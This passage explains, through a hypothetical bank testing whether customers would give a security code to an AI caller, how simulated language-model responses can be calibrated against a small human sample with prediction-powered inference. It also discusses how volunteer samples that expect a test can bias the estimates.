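In a hypothetical example, a bank wants to know how many of its customers would give a security code to an AI caller. A language model plays 10,000 customers, and 30% of these simulated customers give the code. The bank then arranges harmless test calls to 200 randomly chosen real customers and has the model predict whether each one will give the code.

| | Customer gave the code | Customer refused | Total |
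|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted giving it | 24 | 38 | 62 |
| Model predicted refusing | 14 | 124 | 138 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The model predicted that 31% of these customers would give the code, but only 19% did. Its average error was therefore 12 percentage points, which the bank subtracts from the original result:

corrected rate = 30% − (31% − 19%) = 18%

The uncertainty comes mostly from the 200 pairs, with very little from the 10,000 simulated customers. The model's error was +1 for 38 customers, −1 for 14 and 0 for the other 148, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.50. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 18% ± 7 points, or 11% to 25%. The simulation alone would have given a much narrower but incorrect interval of 30% ± 1 point.

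The bank could also have ignored the simulation and used only the 200 customers, for an estimate of 19% ± 5.4 points. That is more precise than the corrected rate, because the model was wrong about so many individuals that subtracting its full error added noise. Prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Hullman and colleagues explain, avoids this by giving the simulation a weight, λ, based on how well it predicts people:

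estimate = 19% − λ × (31% − 30%)

With λ = 1, this gives the same 18% as before. The best weight for these data is about 0.28, which gives 18.7% ± 5.1 points. The bank would get about the same precision by calling 225 customers without simulation, so the 10,000 simulated customers add about as much information as 25 more real ones. Gains in practice have been similar. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped at most as much as adding 1,275 more human ones.

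#### When the human sample has also consented

Calibration assumes that the human sample represents the people and behaviour the researcher wants to know about. In the example, the 200 customers must be a random sample and must respond as they would to a criminal. If they had signed up for a study of phone scams, they might not meet either condition.

Suppose 36% of customers would give the code to a real criminal, but expecting a test halves the rate to 18%. The bank's corrected estimate would be 18%, which is right for volunteers but half the true rate for everyone else. The original simulation's estimate of 30% would have been closer to the true rate. Calling more volunteers would narrow the interval around 18% without bringing the estimate closer to 36%.

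Statistical methods can correct for some differences between volunteers and other people. If too few older customers volunteered, the bank could give more weight to the results from those who did. But weighting cannot remove the effect of expecting a test if everyone in the sample expected one. To estimate that effect, the bank would need to call some customers without warning them, which brings back the ethical problems of covert tests.

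A carefully supervised field experiment could provide that sample for a mild outcome such as clicking a link. For the loss of someone's savings, the available data come from people whom criminals targeted and who reported the loss, so researchers cannot treat the data as a random sample.
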